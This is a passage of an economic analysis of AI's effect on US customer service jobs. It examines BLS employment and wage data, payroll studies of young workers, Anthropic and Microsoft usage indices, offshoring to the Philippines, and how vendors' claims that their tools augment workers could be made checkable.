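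The employer survey doesn't show exactly when the jobs were lost. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*, each estimate pools six half-yearly rounds of answers, and two new rounds replace the two oldest each year. The May 2024 and May 2025 estimates share four rounds, so the whole 4.8% fall comes from replacing answers from November 2021 and May 2022 with answers from November 2024 and May 2025. If customer service workers' share of all jobs shrank steadily, it must have been about 16% lower in the new rounds than in the old ones. That large fall took three years, and some of it may have come before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

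The official category, as defined in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2023, also leaves out workers whose main duty is technical support. It covers people who give "basic or scripted information". The workers who had the assistant tool at the American software company answered technical questions, and most of them lived in the Philippines, so few of them would appear in this count.

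#### What the agency expects next

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects a further loss of 141,800 jobs by 2035, or about 14,000 a year. That is a tenth of the loss in the latest year. In 2025 it reasoned that self-service systems, social media and mobile apps would take over more simple requests, especially in shops, while some companies would keep their own service centres for complex matters such as refunds and insurance cover. *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* also listed customer service among the occupations for which the agency expected limited demand.

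If jobs instead kept disappearing at the employer survey's recent pace of 4.7% a year, about 1.65 million would remain in 2035, compared with the 2.52 million that the agency expects. The agency has been too optimistic before, in its forecasts for medical transcriptionists. However, Forrester's prediction that half of these jobs will go by 2030 would require job losses more than three times as fast as the recent pace. Ashish Nagar's fastest case, 7% a year, is much closer to the recent figures.

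Employers could have made the whole cut without dismissing anyone. The agency expected about 341,700 openings a year in this occupation, all to replace people who move to other kinds of work or leave the labour force. If employers had left a little over two in five of these openings unfilled, employment would have fallen by 148,000.

### One occupation behind the headline

In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics said it was reasonable to expect AI to affect 18 occupations. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while employment in all occupations rose by 0.8%. Bloomberg reported this as the start of "heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI".

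Customer service lost 130,180 jobs, while the 18 occupations together lost about 20,000, or 0.2% of about 10 million. The other 17 therefore gained about 110,000 jobs between them, many of them as medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry. Without medical secretaries, employment in the remaining 17 occupations, which include customer service, fell by 1.6%, or nearly 150,000 jobs, for the second year in a row. The loss in customer service equals almost nine tenths of that.

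The agency warned that its list was not "exhaustive or definitive", and an occupation's inclusion does not show that AI caused its job losses. Since May 2022, the three occupations with the steepest falls in employment have been credit authorizers and checkers (26.2%), broadcast announcers and disc jockeys (20.8%) and sales engineers (13.2%). Radio stations were probably losing listeners to streaming services long before language models could do any of an announcer's work.

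### Why did pay rise while jobs fell?

The median customer service worker earned $19.08 an hour in May 2023 and $21.53 in May 2025, a rise of 12.8%. Consumer prices rose by nearly 6% over the same period, so the workers who remained appear to have gained in real terms. In the second year the customer service median rose by 4.6%, compared with 3.0% for all occupations, whose median reached $24.51.

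However, a median can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a company with five workers on $15, $16, $19, $22 and $25 an hour closes the two lowest-paid jobs, its median rises from $19 to $22. Pay at other points in the range helps show whether this happened in customer service. The figures for May 2025 come from *National Wages* on O*NET OnLine, a government-sponsored careers site that republishes the survey. The last column shows what would have happened if the 9.2% of jobs that disappeared had all been the lowest-paid ones and nobody else's pay had changed. The calculation assumes that pay is spread evenly between the published points.

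| Point in the pay range | May 2023 | May 2025 | Actual change | Change if only the lowest-paid jobs had gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth earn less than | $14.21 | $15.27 | +7.5% | +9.7% |
| Lowest-paid quarter earn less than | $16.72 | $17.72 | +6.0% | +3.9% |
| Median | $19.08 | $21.53 | +12.8% | +4.1% |
| Highest-paid quarter earn more than | $23.31 | $24.89 | +6.8% | +4.0% |
| Highest-paid tenth earn more than | $29.45 | $30.57 | +3.8% | – |

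The wage figures don't fit the simplest version of the idea, that the lowest-paid jobs all went first. If they had, pay at the bottom of the range would have risen 9.7% even without any raises, but it rose only 7.5% with them. Losing those jobs first would also explain only about a third of the increase in the median.

The wage figures are easier to explain if most of the lost jobs paid a little less than the median. Losing them would raise the median by the same 4.1% without pushing up pay at the bottom. Call-centre contractors, which the government groups under business support services, had jobs like this. They employed 269,120 customer service workers in May 2023, at an average of $17.99 an hour, between the 25th percentile and the median. In 2024 they had about 8% of the occupation's jobs, or roughly 225,000. Because that share is rounded, the fall could have been anywhere from 11% to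 22%, but even 11% is more than twice the 4.6% fall in the whole occupation.

If the lowest-paid workers also got larger raises than the highest-paid, as the table suggests, this could explain most of the jump in the median. The average, which depends less on the middle of the range, rose by only 7.1%, from $20.92 to $22.40, or a little over 1% after inflation. That increase is a better guide to what an ordinary support worker gained.

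If Autor and Thompson's argument is right, customer-facing AI should lead to fewer jobs and slightly higher pay. But the figures would look the same if contractors had moved their lowest-paid work to another country, with no AI involved.

### Young workers in payroll records

Job counts can't show why jobs disappeared. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find a cause, using records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It covers the whole economy, unlike the study of the assistant tool, which Brynjolfsson also led. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could help with a job's tasks or take them over, and divided them into five groups. Customer service is in the most exposed group.

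Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6 to 9%. The government's household survey could hardly have detected this, because it covers at most 51,000 employed people of all ages each month. The payroll sample includes at least 250,000 people aged 22 to 25.

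Companies in trouble might happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs, so the researchers compared workers inside the same company in the same month. If high interest rates force a company to cut back, the cuts should also affect its less exposed jobs, and the comparison removes that shared effect. Young workers in exposed jobs still fell well behind.

The same team extended the data to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. The researchers express the difference as a gap:

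0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%. About half of the 19% gap is jobs that disappeared, and the rest is growth that exposed occupations missed. Companies mainly hired fewer young people, rather than losing or laying off more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

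These results could be consistent with the finding that assistant tools help beginners most. A company that can make a beginner productive in two months may need fewer beginners, or customer-facing AI may now answer the easy questions on which beginners used to learn. The researchers suggest a more general reason, which is that language models are good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and young workers have little else to offer. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and rarely write down.

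#### Customer service in the payroll data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the figures every month. In October 2026 it showed noticeable declines among customer service workers in the two youngest age groups, up to age 30, and growth in every older group.

That pattern can't explain the fall in the official count. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of all workers in the payroll sample in November 2022. Even if their share in customer service had been twice as high and a fifth of their jobs had disappeared, total employment in the occupation would have fallen by only 3%. The employer survey shows a fall three times as large in two years, which means that many older workers must have lost their jobs or left without being replaced at some employers.

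They may have worked for companies that the payroll sample leaves out. It includes only companies that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so a call-centre contractor that closes drops out of the data. ADP's clients also tend to grow faster than the average American company, and the 2025 version of the study excluded part-time workers. The payroll data are therefore good for comparing age groups within surviving companies, but poor for measuring the size of the occupation.

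One result in the 2025 study suggests that experience protects support workers less than it protects programmers. In occupations where few people have a college degree, employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI diverged among workers up to age 40. Customer service typically requires only a high school diploma.

#### How much of the gap did AI cause?

Entry-level hiring fell much more in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim to know why. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies, allow for interest rates and remote work, or use other measures of exposure. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they accept that interest rates affect total employment but do not think they explain the gap. This is their answer to arguments like Iscenko and Millet's, that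 job advertisements began to fall in 2022 because of rising rates.

They also list evidence against their own interpretation. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, some differences between the groups began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. With the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford dashboard attributes the earlier part mostly to causes other than AI. AI vendors could fairly cite this against claims that ChatGPT caused job losses in 2023.

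The dashboard's figures for women are another reason for caution. In the past year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations but also by 3.6% in the least exposed, so something other than AI was evidently making it harder for young women to find work. The gap was wider among men of the same age, whose employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed.

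### Did jobs survive where AI assists?

The payroll study also tests the vendors' main promise, that people do not lose their jobs to AI that augments them. It sorts occupations by how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the tasks involved, based on the company's own classification of conversations. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands a task over to Claude, and as augmentation if the person works through the task with it.

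In the 2025 version, employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly automated tasks and grew where augmentation was most common. The 2026 update reports flat or rising employment in the augmented occupations, particularly among experienced workers. Goldman Sachs found a similar pattern in job openings, according to the Daily Herald. Openings have fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI can substitute for people, and have fallen more gradually in occupations where it augments people.

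The newest payroll figures are less encouraging for young workers. On the dashboard, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds still tends to fall or grow more slowly in occupations where a larger share of AI use is automation. A larger share of augmentation, in which people use AI as a helper, shows no clear relationship with their employment. These results are compatible because the classification puts some conversations in neither category. The measure is indirect, since it records what Claude's users do, and many of them may not work in the occupation a task belongs to.

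### Why other studies found smaller effects

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for the same pattern in public data. In the household survey, young workers in highly exposed jobs had again fallen behind, after allowing for what happened to older workers and to other jobs. But the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, and the gap came from growth elsewhere.

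The economists Humlum and Vestergaard used Denmark's official records and found minimal effects on the earnings and hours of early-career workers, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the 2025 version of their study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It contrasts them with a British study in which companies highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs.

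Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared changes in employment across occupations from 2019 to 2024 in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, using scores for how well Microsoft's Copilot could help with each occupation. Employment grew by 4%, from about 8.3 to 8.6 million, in the 38 occupations with the highest scores, and fell by 1% in the 35 with the lowest. They conclude that exposure to AI did not automatically lead to job losses, at least in the short run.

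Most of the exposed occupations shrank, but the group grew because a few large ones gained many jobs, such as market research analysts (up 27%) and management analysts (up 26%). Customer service, by far the largest occupation in the group, shrank by 7%. Working back from the official counts, it went from about 2.93 to 2.73 million jobs, while the other 37 occupations together grew by about 10%. Customer service lost roughly 70,000 jobs in the four years to 2023 and 133,000 in the year after. Related telephone jobs shrank much more over the five years, with telemarketers down 51% and switchboard operators down 47%.

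The Chicago study also reports that pay in customer service rose by 22%. Prices rose by about 23% over the same five years, so pay after inflation hardly changed. Broady and colleagues point out that in shrinking occupations the remaining workers may be more experienced than those who left, which would increase average pay even if nobody got a raise.

| Study | Place and period | Comparison | Finding |
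|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States, November 2022 to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs | Gap of 19% |
| *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* | United States, household survey | Young and older workers, in exposed and other jobs | Young workers fell behind, but their number in exposed jobs hardly changed |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, 2025 version | Earnings and hours at the start of careers | Minimal effects |
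| Broady and colleagues | United States, 2019 to 2024 | Whole occupations | Exposed occupations +4%, customer service –7% |

Accounting for age resolves much of the disagreement. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up only 7.4% of the payroll sample, and only some of them work in exposed jobs, so a 19% employment shortfall among those in exposed jobs lowers total employment by less than 1.4%. A study of all ages would struggle to tell that from ordinary fluctuations, so it could find no overall effect even if young workers were harmed.

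The studies also cover different periods, which affects how they compare. The Chicago data end in 2024, the first year in which the payroll researchers find a significant effect with their strictest controls. The 2025 version of the Danish study can't cover the months when the American gap widened from 15% to 19%.

Some of the remaining difference between the studies comes from what the researchers measured. The payroll study finds an effect on the number of jobs but almost none on base pay, so on pay it agrees with the Danish result. Its pay figures exclude bonuses, which can be a large part of what support workers earn, so it would miss some changes in pay.

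Countries may also respond differently to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list labour-market institutions, how AI use is measured and statistical methods as possible reasons why their results differ from Denmark's, without choosing among them. Until someone applies one method to both countries, the Danish result is a good reason not to assume that other places will follow the American pattern, but it is weak evidence that American support workers are safe.

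### Did the work move abroad?

US support jobs can disappear because a company has hired people in Manila, whether or not it uses AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, attributes the growth of such work overseas to the Jevons paradox, arguing that AI makes calls cheaper, so companies buy more of them. Rogelberg reports that Slok used figures from the Philippine outsourcing industry's association, which show employment rising every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubling to 2 million. Slok also points to unemployment, which fell in the Philippines from 9% in 2021 to about 4% in March 2026 and stayed at around 7% in India.

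National unemployment rates are poor evidence of what happened to customer service jobs. The Philippine rate was high in 2021 because of the pandemic, and it later fell mostly because the country recovered. The country's outsourcing industry employs about 2 million people in a labour force of roughly 50 million. If it dismissed 100,000 of them and none found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. India's labour force is many times larger, so layoffs of the same size at its call centres would change the national rate even less.

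The employment figures are better evidence, but they come from a trade association that promotes the industry to foreign clients and to its own government. They also cover more than call centres, because the association represents information technology and business-process companies, whose staff include people who never speak to a customer. Slok treats all 2 million as call-centre workers.

Most of the growth also came too early to be an effect of generative AI, since ChatGPT did not exist for most of those nine years. Nearly doubling in that time means growth of about 7% a year, but the association expected only about 3% in 2026. If hiring matches that forecast, growth will be slower than Slok's argument would predict for a period when the software was improving quickly.

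#### Growth in one country, losses in another

Slok's inference fails if Philippine workers took over jobs from richer countries, and the figures are consistent with this. Customer service employment in the American employer survey fell by 263,000 between 2023 and 2025. If the Philippine industry had kept growing by 7% a year, it would have added about 240,000 jobs in the same two years. The similar size doesn't prove that jobs moved, because Philippine companies serve many countries and do other kinds of work. But someone who looked at only one of the two countries would see either an expanding industry in the Philippines or a shrinking one in the United States.

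Lower pay in the Philippines gives companies a strong reason to move call-centre work there. According to Rogelberg, Philippine call-centre workers earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, while the American average is about $2,866.

Worldwide job totals are a good test of whether cheaper calls are expanding the industry, because moving a job from one country to another doesn't change them. Revelio Labs' worldwide count has fallen since the end of 2023, which suggests that job gains in the Philippines did not make up for losses elsewhere. Cavell expects growth, but that is a forecast, so Revelio's figure deserves more weight here. Neither is an official count.

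AI may have encouraged this offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle, and compared the effect to eBay's machine translation, which increased exports. The assistant tool that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied may have had a similar effect by helping workers in the Philippines write more fluent English. Such a tool makes a worker in Manila a closer substitute for one in Arizona who earns several times as much. The vendor could accurately say that it had augmented the first worker, even if the tool also contributed to the second losing a job.

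## Do AI companies' own usage figures show augmentation?

Anthropic's usage figures show augmentation only in part. A little over half of the conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, count as augmentation, but most of the work that businesses sent to Claude through their own software in 2025 counted as automation. Both figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, whose data the payroll researchers used to sort occupations. The index records how people use one company's product and does not measure how many people an employer needs.

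### How Anthropic sorts conversations

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in the first report. The researchers took one million conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans in December 2024 and January 2025, leaving out business customers. Claude then matched each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 work tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and to one of five patterns. The researchers checked a sample of its choices by hand.

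| Pattern | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user asks Claude to format a document and leaves it at that |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The user asks for a fix to a program, then reports the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks how neural networks work |
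| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check a database query they wrote |

This is close to the weakest of the four meanings of "augment", that a person stays involved. Someone who asks for a strategy and then one revision may have written none of the strategy. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see what users do with Claude's answers, and that the true share of augmentation could be higher because people may edit the answers outside the chat. But a translator who corrects a machine's draft also works outside the chat, and agencies have cut what they pay for that work.

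### The shares from 2025 to 2026

The table lists Claude.ai separately from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The shares don't always add up to 100% because some conversations fit neither group.

| Conversations from | Claude.ai, augmentation | Claude.ai, automation | API, augmentation | API, automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 57% | 43% | – | – |
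| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | – | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | Slightly higher | Sharply lower |

The August figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026), which also restated the first split as 56% and 41%. The 53% comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site. The latest report, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), gives no overall split in its main text. In November the Anthropic dashboard was still dated June.

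The shifts between automation and augmentation on Claude.ai are small enough for the choice of classifying model to matter. Appel and colleagues classified the August 2025 conversations with two versions of Claude, and 49% counted as automation with the newer version and 45% with the older one. They announced that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time, but with the older version augmentation would probably have stayed ahead. Three months later Anthropic reported that automation had fallen by four points and augmentation was ahead again. By then it had changed the classifying model again. Anthropic calls the effect of such changes modest, but the effect it measured on the August conversations was as large as the fall it later reported. The rise in directive conversations from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August is better supported, because the increase was also significant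 with the older version.

The distinction between augmentation and automation is also thin. In the first report, asking for a draft and then for concrete metrics counts as iteration, a form of augmentation. In the June 2026 report, "edit this email…make it more casual" is an example of a feedback loop, a form of automation. In both cases a person asks for a piece of writing and then for a change to it. A vendor could raise its reported share of augmentation by reclassifying such exchanges, although nothing suggests that Anthropic did so.

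In November 2025, only 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, while 35% were personal and 19% were coursework. The augmentation share includes non-work conversations, such as a student asking Claude to explain a theorem.

The API figures are closer to what buyers do, since about three quarters of those records concerned work. But each record is a single prompt and answer, with no link to earlier requests, so a long exchange can look like a series of separate orders. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data while augmentation rose only slightly, so many more records must have fitted neither group. This may be because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounted for a growing share of the traffic and splits each job into many small requests. The fall in automation is therefore poor evidence that businesses had begun to work with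 Claude instead of delegating to it.

Work can also move between the Claude.ai and API samples. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, where people delegate more. Anthropic's products also differ in how much people delegate. The typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat products, while the typical Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Automation could therefore be growing overall even if its share on Claude.ai stays steady. Outsiders cannot calculate a combined figure because Anthropic draws one million records from each source regardless of its traffic.

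### Support, translation and transcription

Customer support is the clearest case of automation in the index. In a labour-market study Anthropic published in March 2026, its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory estimated how much of each occupation's work people were already doing with Claude. Customer service representatives ranked second of about 800 occupations, behind computer programmers at 75% and ahead of data entry workers at 67%. They ranked so high mainly because businesses were handling tasks such as payment and billing questions through the API.

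Even here the categories can mislead, because Claude sorts exchanges by their text and can't tell who used to do the work. When an assistant tool like the one Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied requests a suggested reply from the model, the exchange could easily be classed as full delegation in the API data, although a support worker decides what to send. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot to explain a bill, the exchange could be classed as learning, and so as augmentation, with no support worker involved.

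In the first report, nearly all the validation conversations, in which people ask Claude to check their work, were about translations. That looks good for translators, but validation was the smallest of the five patterns, and Anthropic's standard example of a directive request is "translate this document". In the June 2026 data, 42% of the conversations that produced a translation were for work and 44% were personal. Many of the people translating for work were probably not translators. If some of them used to pay a freelancer, the index doesn't count the lost orders.

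Medical transcriptionists moved up the ranking in January 2026, when Anthropic began to weight tasks by how long they take and how often Claude succeeds at them, as judged by Claude. They rose because their few covered tasks fill most of their day. The higher ranking fairly describes how exposed the work is, but hospitals transcribe with speech software from Microsoft and others. Anthropic can't see how that software is used, so its index would have missed most of what happened to transcriptionists over the past 25 years.

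### Microsoft's Copilot study and the ChatGPT data

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examined which occupations consist of work that people already do successfully with AI. It analysed 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

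For each conversation, an OpenAI model listed the work activities the user was trying to carry out and, separately, those the chatbot performed. For example, if a user wants to repair a machine and the chatbot explains how, the chatbot assists a mechanic by doing some of a trainer's work. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activities in common. Using two lists is more informative than Anthropic's single label because it separates the job that gets help from the job whose tasks the chatbot does.

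An occupation's score depends on whether its activities appear often enough in the data, how often the chatbot completes them, whether it handles a reasonably large part of them, and how important they are to the job. Interpreters and translators came out near the top. The researchers warned against reading the ranking as a forecast of job losses. The method supports that warning, since the scores don't include prices, wages or staff numbers. The scores reflect that translation is a large part of a translator's job and that the chatbot does it fairly well, but they don't measure how much more translation clients would buy if it were cheaper.

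The sorting was also rough. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two people who labelled the same conversations scored 0.51, and a person and the software scored 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to overlapping categories, which often leave no right answer.

Researchers have also sorted ChatGPT conversations by work activity, using a method that, according to Tomlinson and colleagues, they adopted from them. Those studies did not score occupations, so they offer even less evidence about jobs. Other researchers test models on specially written occupational tasks and grade the results. Tomlinson and colleagues consider this a more thorough test of quality than their own, but the tasks may not resemble the mix that people bring to a chatbot. Passing shows that a model could do some of the work, but an employer still has to decide whether to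 use it and how many people to keep.

### What outsiders can do with the data

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that don't always suit it, including the 77%. Between February 2025 and June 2026 it released six reports with their task-level data, and it has since described a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's use. Microsoft also put its scores online. Neither company releases the conversations, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can recalculate the results but can't reclassify the conversations.

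Anthropic's privacy rules also make the data harder to reuse, because they hide small groups of conversations, and for some tasks the hidden share is large. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a study that builds a theory of automation on the index, labels each task by whichever group has the larger visible share. It labels conferring with clients to exchange information as "augmentation" based on 45% of the task's conversations. The other 55% are hidden, and if enough of them were automated, the label would be wrong.

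### From conversations to jobs

Journalists have drawn conflicting conclusions about jobs from the index. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". The underlying figure, 77%, was a share of API records, not companies, so one customer sending a million requests counts as much as a thousand customers sending a thousand each. Four months later, when the Claude.ai split had moved back towards augmentation, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) concluded that AI was changing how people work, "not if people work", which the conversations could not have shown either.

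Suppose ten support workers spend 30% of their time writing to customers, and drafting with Claude halves that time. They go back and forth with Claude over every letter, so every conversation counts as augmentation. This frees 15% of the team's time, so the work now needs eight and a half people. When one worker leaves, the employer can save a salary by not hiring a replacement, and the index will still show only augmentation.

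Anthropic's own economists seem to treat augmentation as a smaller risk to jobs than automation, not as protection. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of exposure, which they describe as a measure of displacement risk, gives automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight. If people did 60% of a job with Claude, the job would score 60% if they delegated all of that work and 30% if they collaborated with Claude throughout. The half weight is an assumption.

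They then looked for effects in the US household survey, comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could have detected a difference of about one percentage point.

Unemployment is a poor measure of job losses through attrition. Even a fall in employment as large as the recent one in American customer service can happen with no visible rise in unemployment. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on an essay in which McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He may well be right, but employment in the exposed occupations could still have fallen.

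The study's hiring figures fit the payroll evidence better. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result only just reached statistical significance. There was no such fall among older workers. The economists note that young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, taken different ones or returned to education. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of these results in March because its labels were reversed.

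Anthropic has also surveyed about 9,700 of its users on what they expect, and could link their answers to their usage. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. One in ten thought they would probably lose their job within a year, but over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. In separate research, Anthropic found that users in the most exposed quarter of jobs mentioned worrying about job loss three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Such surveys leave out people who have no use for Claude because they have already lost the work. Computing workers were also overrepresented, making up 30% of the 9,700 respondents but 4% of American workers.

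Interviews with business customers give more direct evidence about hiring and layoffs than usage figures do. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Customers who agree to talk to their supplier are not a random sample, and managers may prefer not to mention layoffs. But Anthropic gains little from reporting that its customers hire fewer people, so that finding is more believable.

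In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools, which is augmentation in the second sense. Over the same period, junior technical posts became a smaller share of the company's hiring. This doesn't prove that jobs were lost, because in a company growing this fast the number of junior hires can rise even as their share falls. However, its hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy and less on technical expertise, and applicants straight out of college have had little chance to show judgment or autonomy.

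## What would make a developer's statement about jobs checkable?

Usage figures can't show whether a developer kept its promises about jobs, and the public reassurances from IBM, Google and Microsoft left out most of the details needed to test them fairly. A checkable statement would include those details, and someone other than the developer would be able to see the data.

### The vendors' defence

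Vendors can reasonably answer that the buyer decides how many people to employ. Verizon moved support workers into selling when its assistant tool saved them time, but another company could use the same tool and stop replacing people who leave. Products also change after a vendor describes them. Software that only drafts replies this year may, under the same name, close cases on its own in two years.

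Vendors can also argue that nobody forecasts jobs well. Government economists, who had no commercial stake, expected rapid growth in medical transcription just before it shrank. Executives also disagree. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI layoffs, cites Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who believes AI will replace half of white-collar workers, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and expects AI mainly to augment workers. In an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Klinova wrote that robust methods for telling labour-complementing AI from labour-saving AI are "hard to come by".

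This defence also weakens the vendors' promise, because a vendor that can't know whether its buyers will cut jobs has no basis for reassuring workers. It could honestly say only that buyers can use the tool to serve more customers or to employ fewer people.

### What the vendor controls

A vendor controls the design of its tool, so it can guarantee that the software never sends a reply until a support worker approves it. Anyone with a copy can test this. The guarantee covers only the weakest meaning of augmentation, but the vendor can keep it regardless of what the buyer does.

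The vendor also chooses how to charge, which affects whether it gains when jobs disappear. Suppose a buyer has 100 support workers and pays the vendor $100 a month for each. If the buyer cuts its staff to 87, the vendor's monthly income falls from $10,000 to $8,700. If the vendor instead charges $1 for each case its software resolves alone, its income grows with every case that no longer reaches a person.

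Vendors that charge per worker hold some evidence about jobs, because their bills show how many people at each buyer have access to the tool. A fall from 100 licences to 87 may only mean that some people never used it, so the vendor would have to ask the buyer. But it could publish the change in licences across all customers that have had the tool for two years. These figures would describe the past, so the difficulty of forecasting would not justify leaving them out.

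A vendor could also give workers the same estimates it gives buyers. Google, for example, paid for a study of how many hours its call-centre software would save, and it could quote that figure whenever it says the software empowers support workers. Because products change, a vendor can attach a version number and an end date to its promise, and withdraw the promise if the tool starts closing cases on its own.

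### What audits of environmental predictions found

Companies that want to build a mine or a power station also have to predict its effects. Many countries require them to publish these predictions in an environmental impact statement, which covers things such as water, noise and wildlife. Researchers have audited some of these projects by comparing the predictions with what happened.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to check 865 predictions from 28 British projects. It could test only 488 of them (56%), and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate.

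The auditors confirmed only 44% of the companies' predictions when the 377 they could not test are included. A company could improve its apparent record by keeping its riskiest predictions vague, because auditors would then drop them from the count. The auditors probably could not have tested Och's sentence about translation experts either.

According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 Australian environmental impact statements for a study published in 1991 and found the predictions less than 50% accurate. Buckley selected only predictions specific enough to test, and their average accuracy was 44%. That figure averages how accurate each prediction was, while the British 79% is the share of predictions that passed, so the two aren't comparable.

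Predictions averaged 33% accuracy where the damage was worse than predicted, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. Part of that gap comes from the grouping, since every exactly correct prediction falls into the second group. The gap should still worry anyone who relies on a company's forecast of the harm it will cause.

These audits partly support the vendors. Numerical forecasts often miss by a wide margin, even for physical effects at one site. But the British auditors could test more than half of the predictions, and most of those held up reasonably well, so a company can make useful predictions if they are specific.

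Publishing predictions achieves little if nobody checks them later, because forecasters can't improve their forecasts without learning how they turned out. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) described monitoring and auditing as two of the weakest parts of EIA worldwide. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, concluded that the lack of monitoring had "greatly hampered the development of predictive methods".

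An AI vendor's statement would be harder to check than a mining company's in one respect, because a mine affects one place while a tool's effects are spread across all its buyers. Unlike mining companies, vendors also have no legal duty to predict how their tools will affect jobs, so they can say nothing, or say only what sounds good.

### A checkable version of the promise

"Our tool augments support workers" could mean any of four things, and a vendor that wants people to believe the stronger ones has to promise something about jobs and pay. An invented vendor with 400 new customers might write:

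> We will randomly choose 200 of these customers to start using version 4 of our assistant tool in January 2027. The other 200 will start in January 2028. At the end of 2027, the first group will on average have at most 3% fewer support workers than the second, relative to their starting numbers and including contractors and staff abroad. Its support workers' hourly pay, including bonuses, will be at most 2% lower. A university will collect the payroll figures from both groups and publish the result by June 2028. If either gap exceeds these limits, we will stop saying that the tool augments workers.

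The 3% limit is demanding because a tool that makes workers 15% faster lets a buyer do the same work with 13% fewer people. The vendor is therefore counting on its customers to put most of the saved time to other uses instead of cutting staff.

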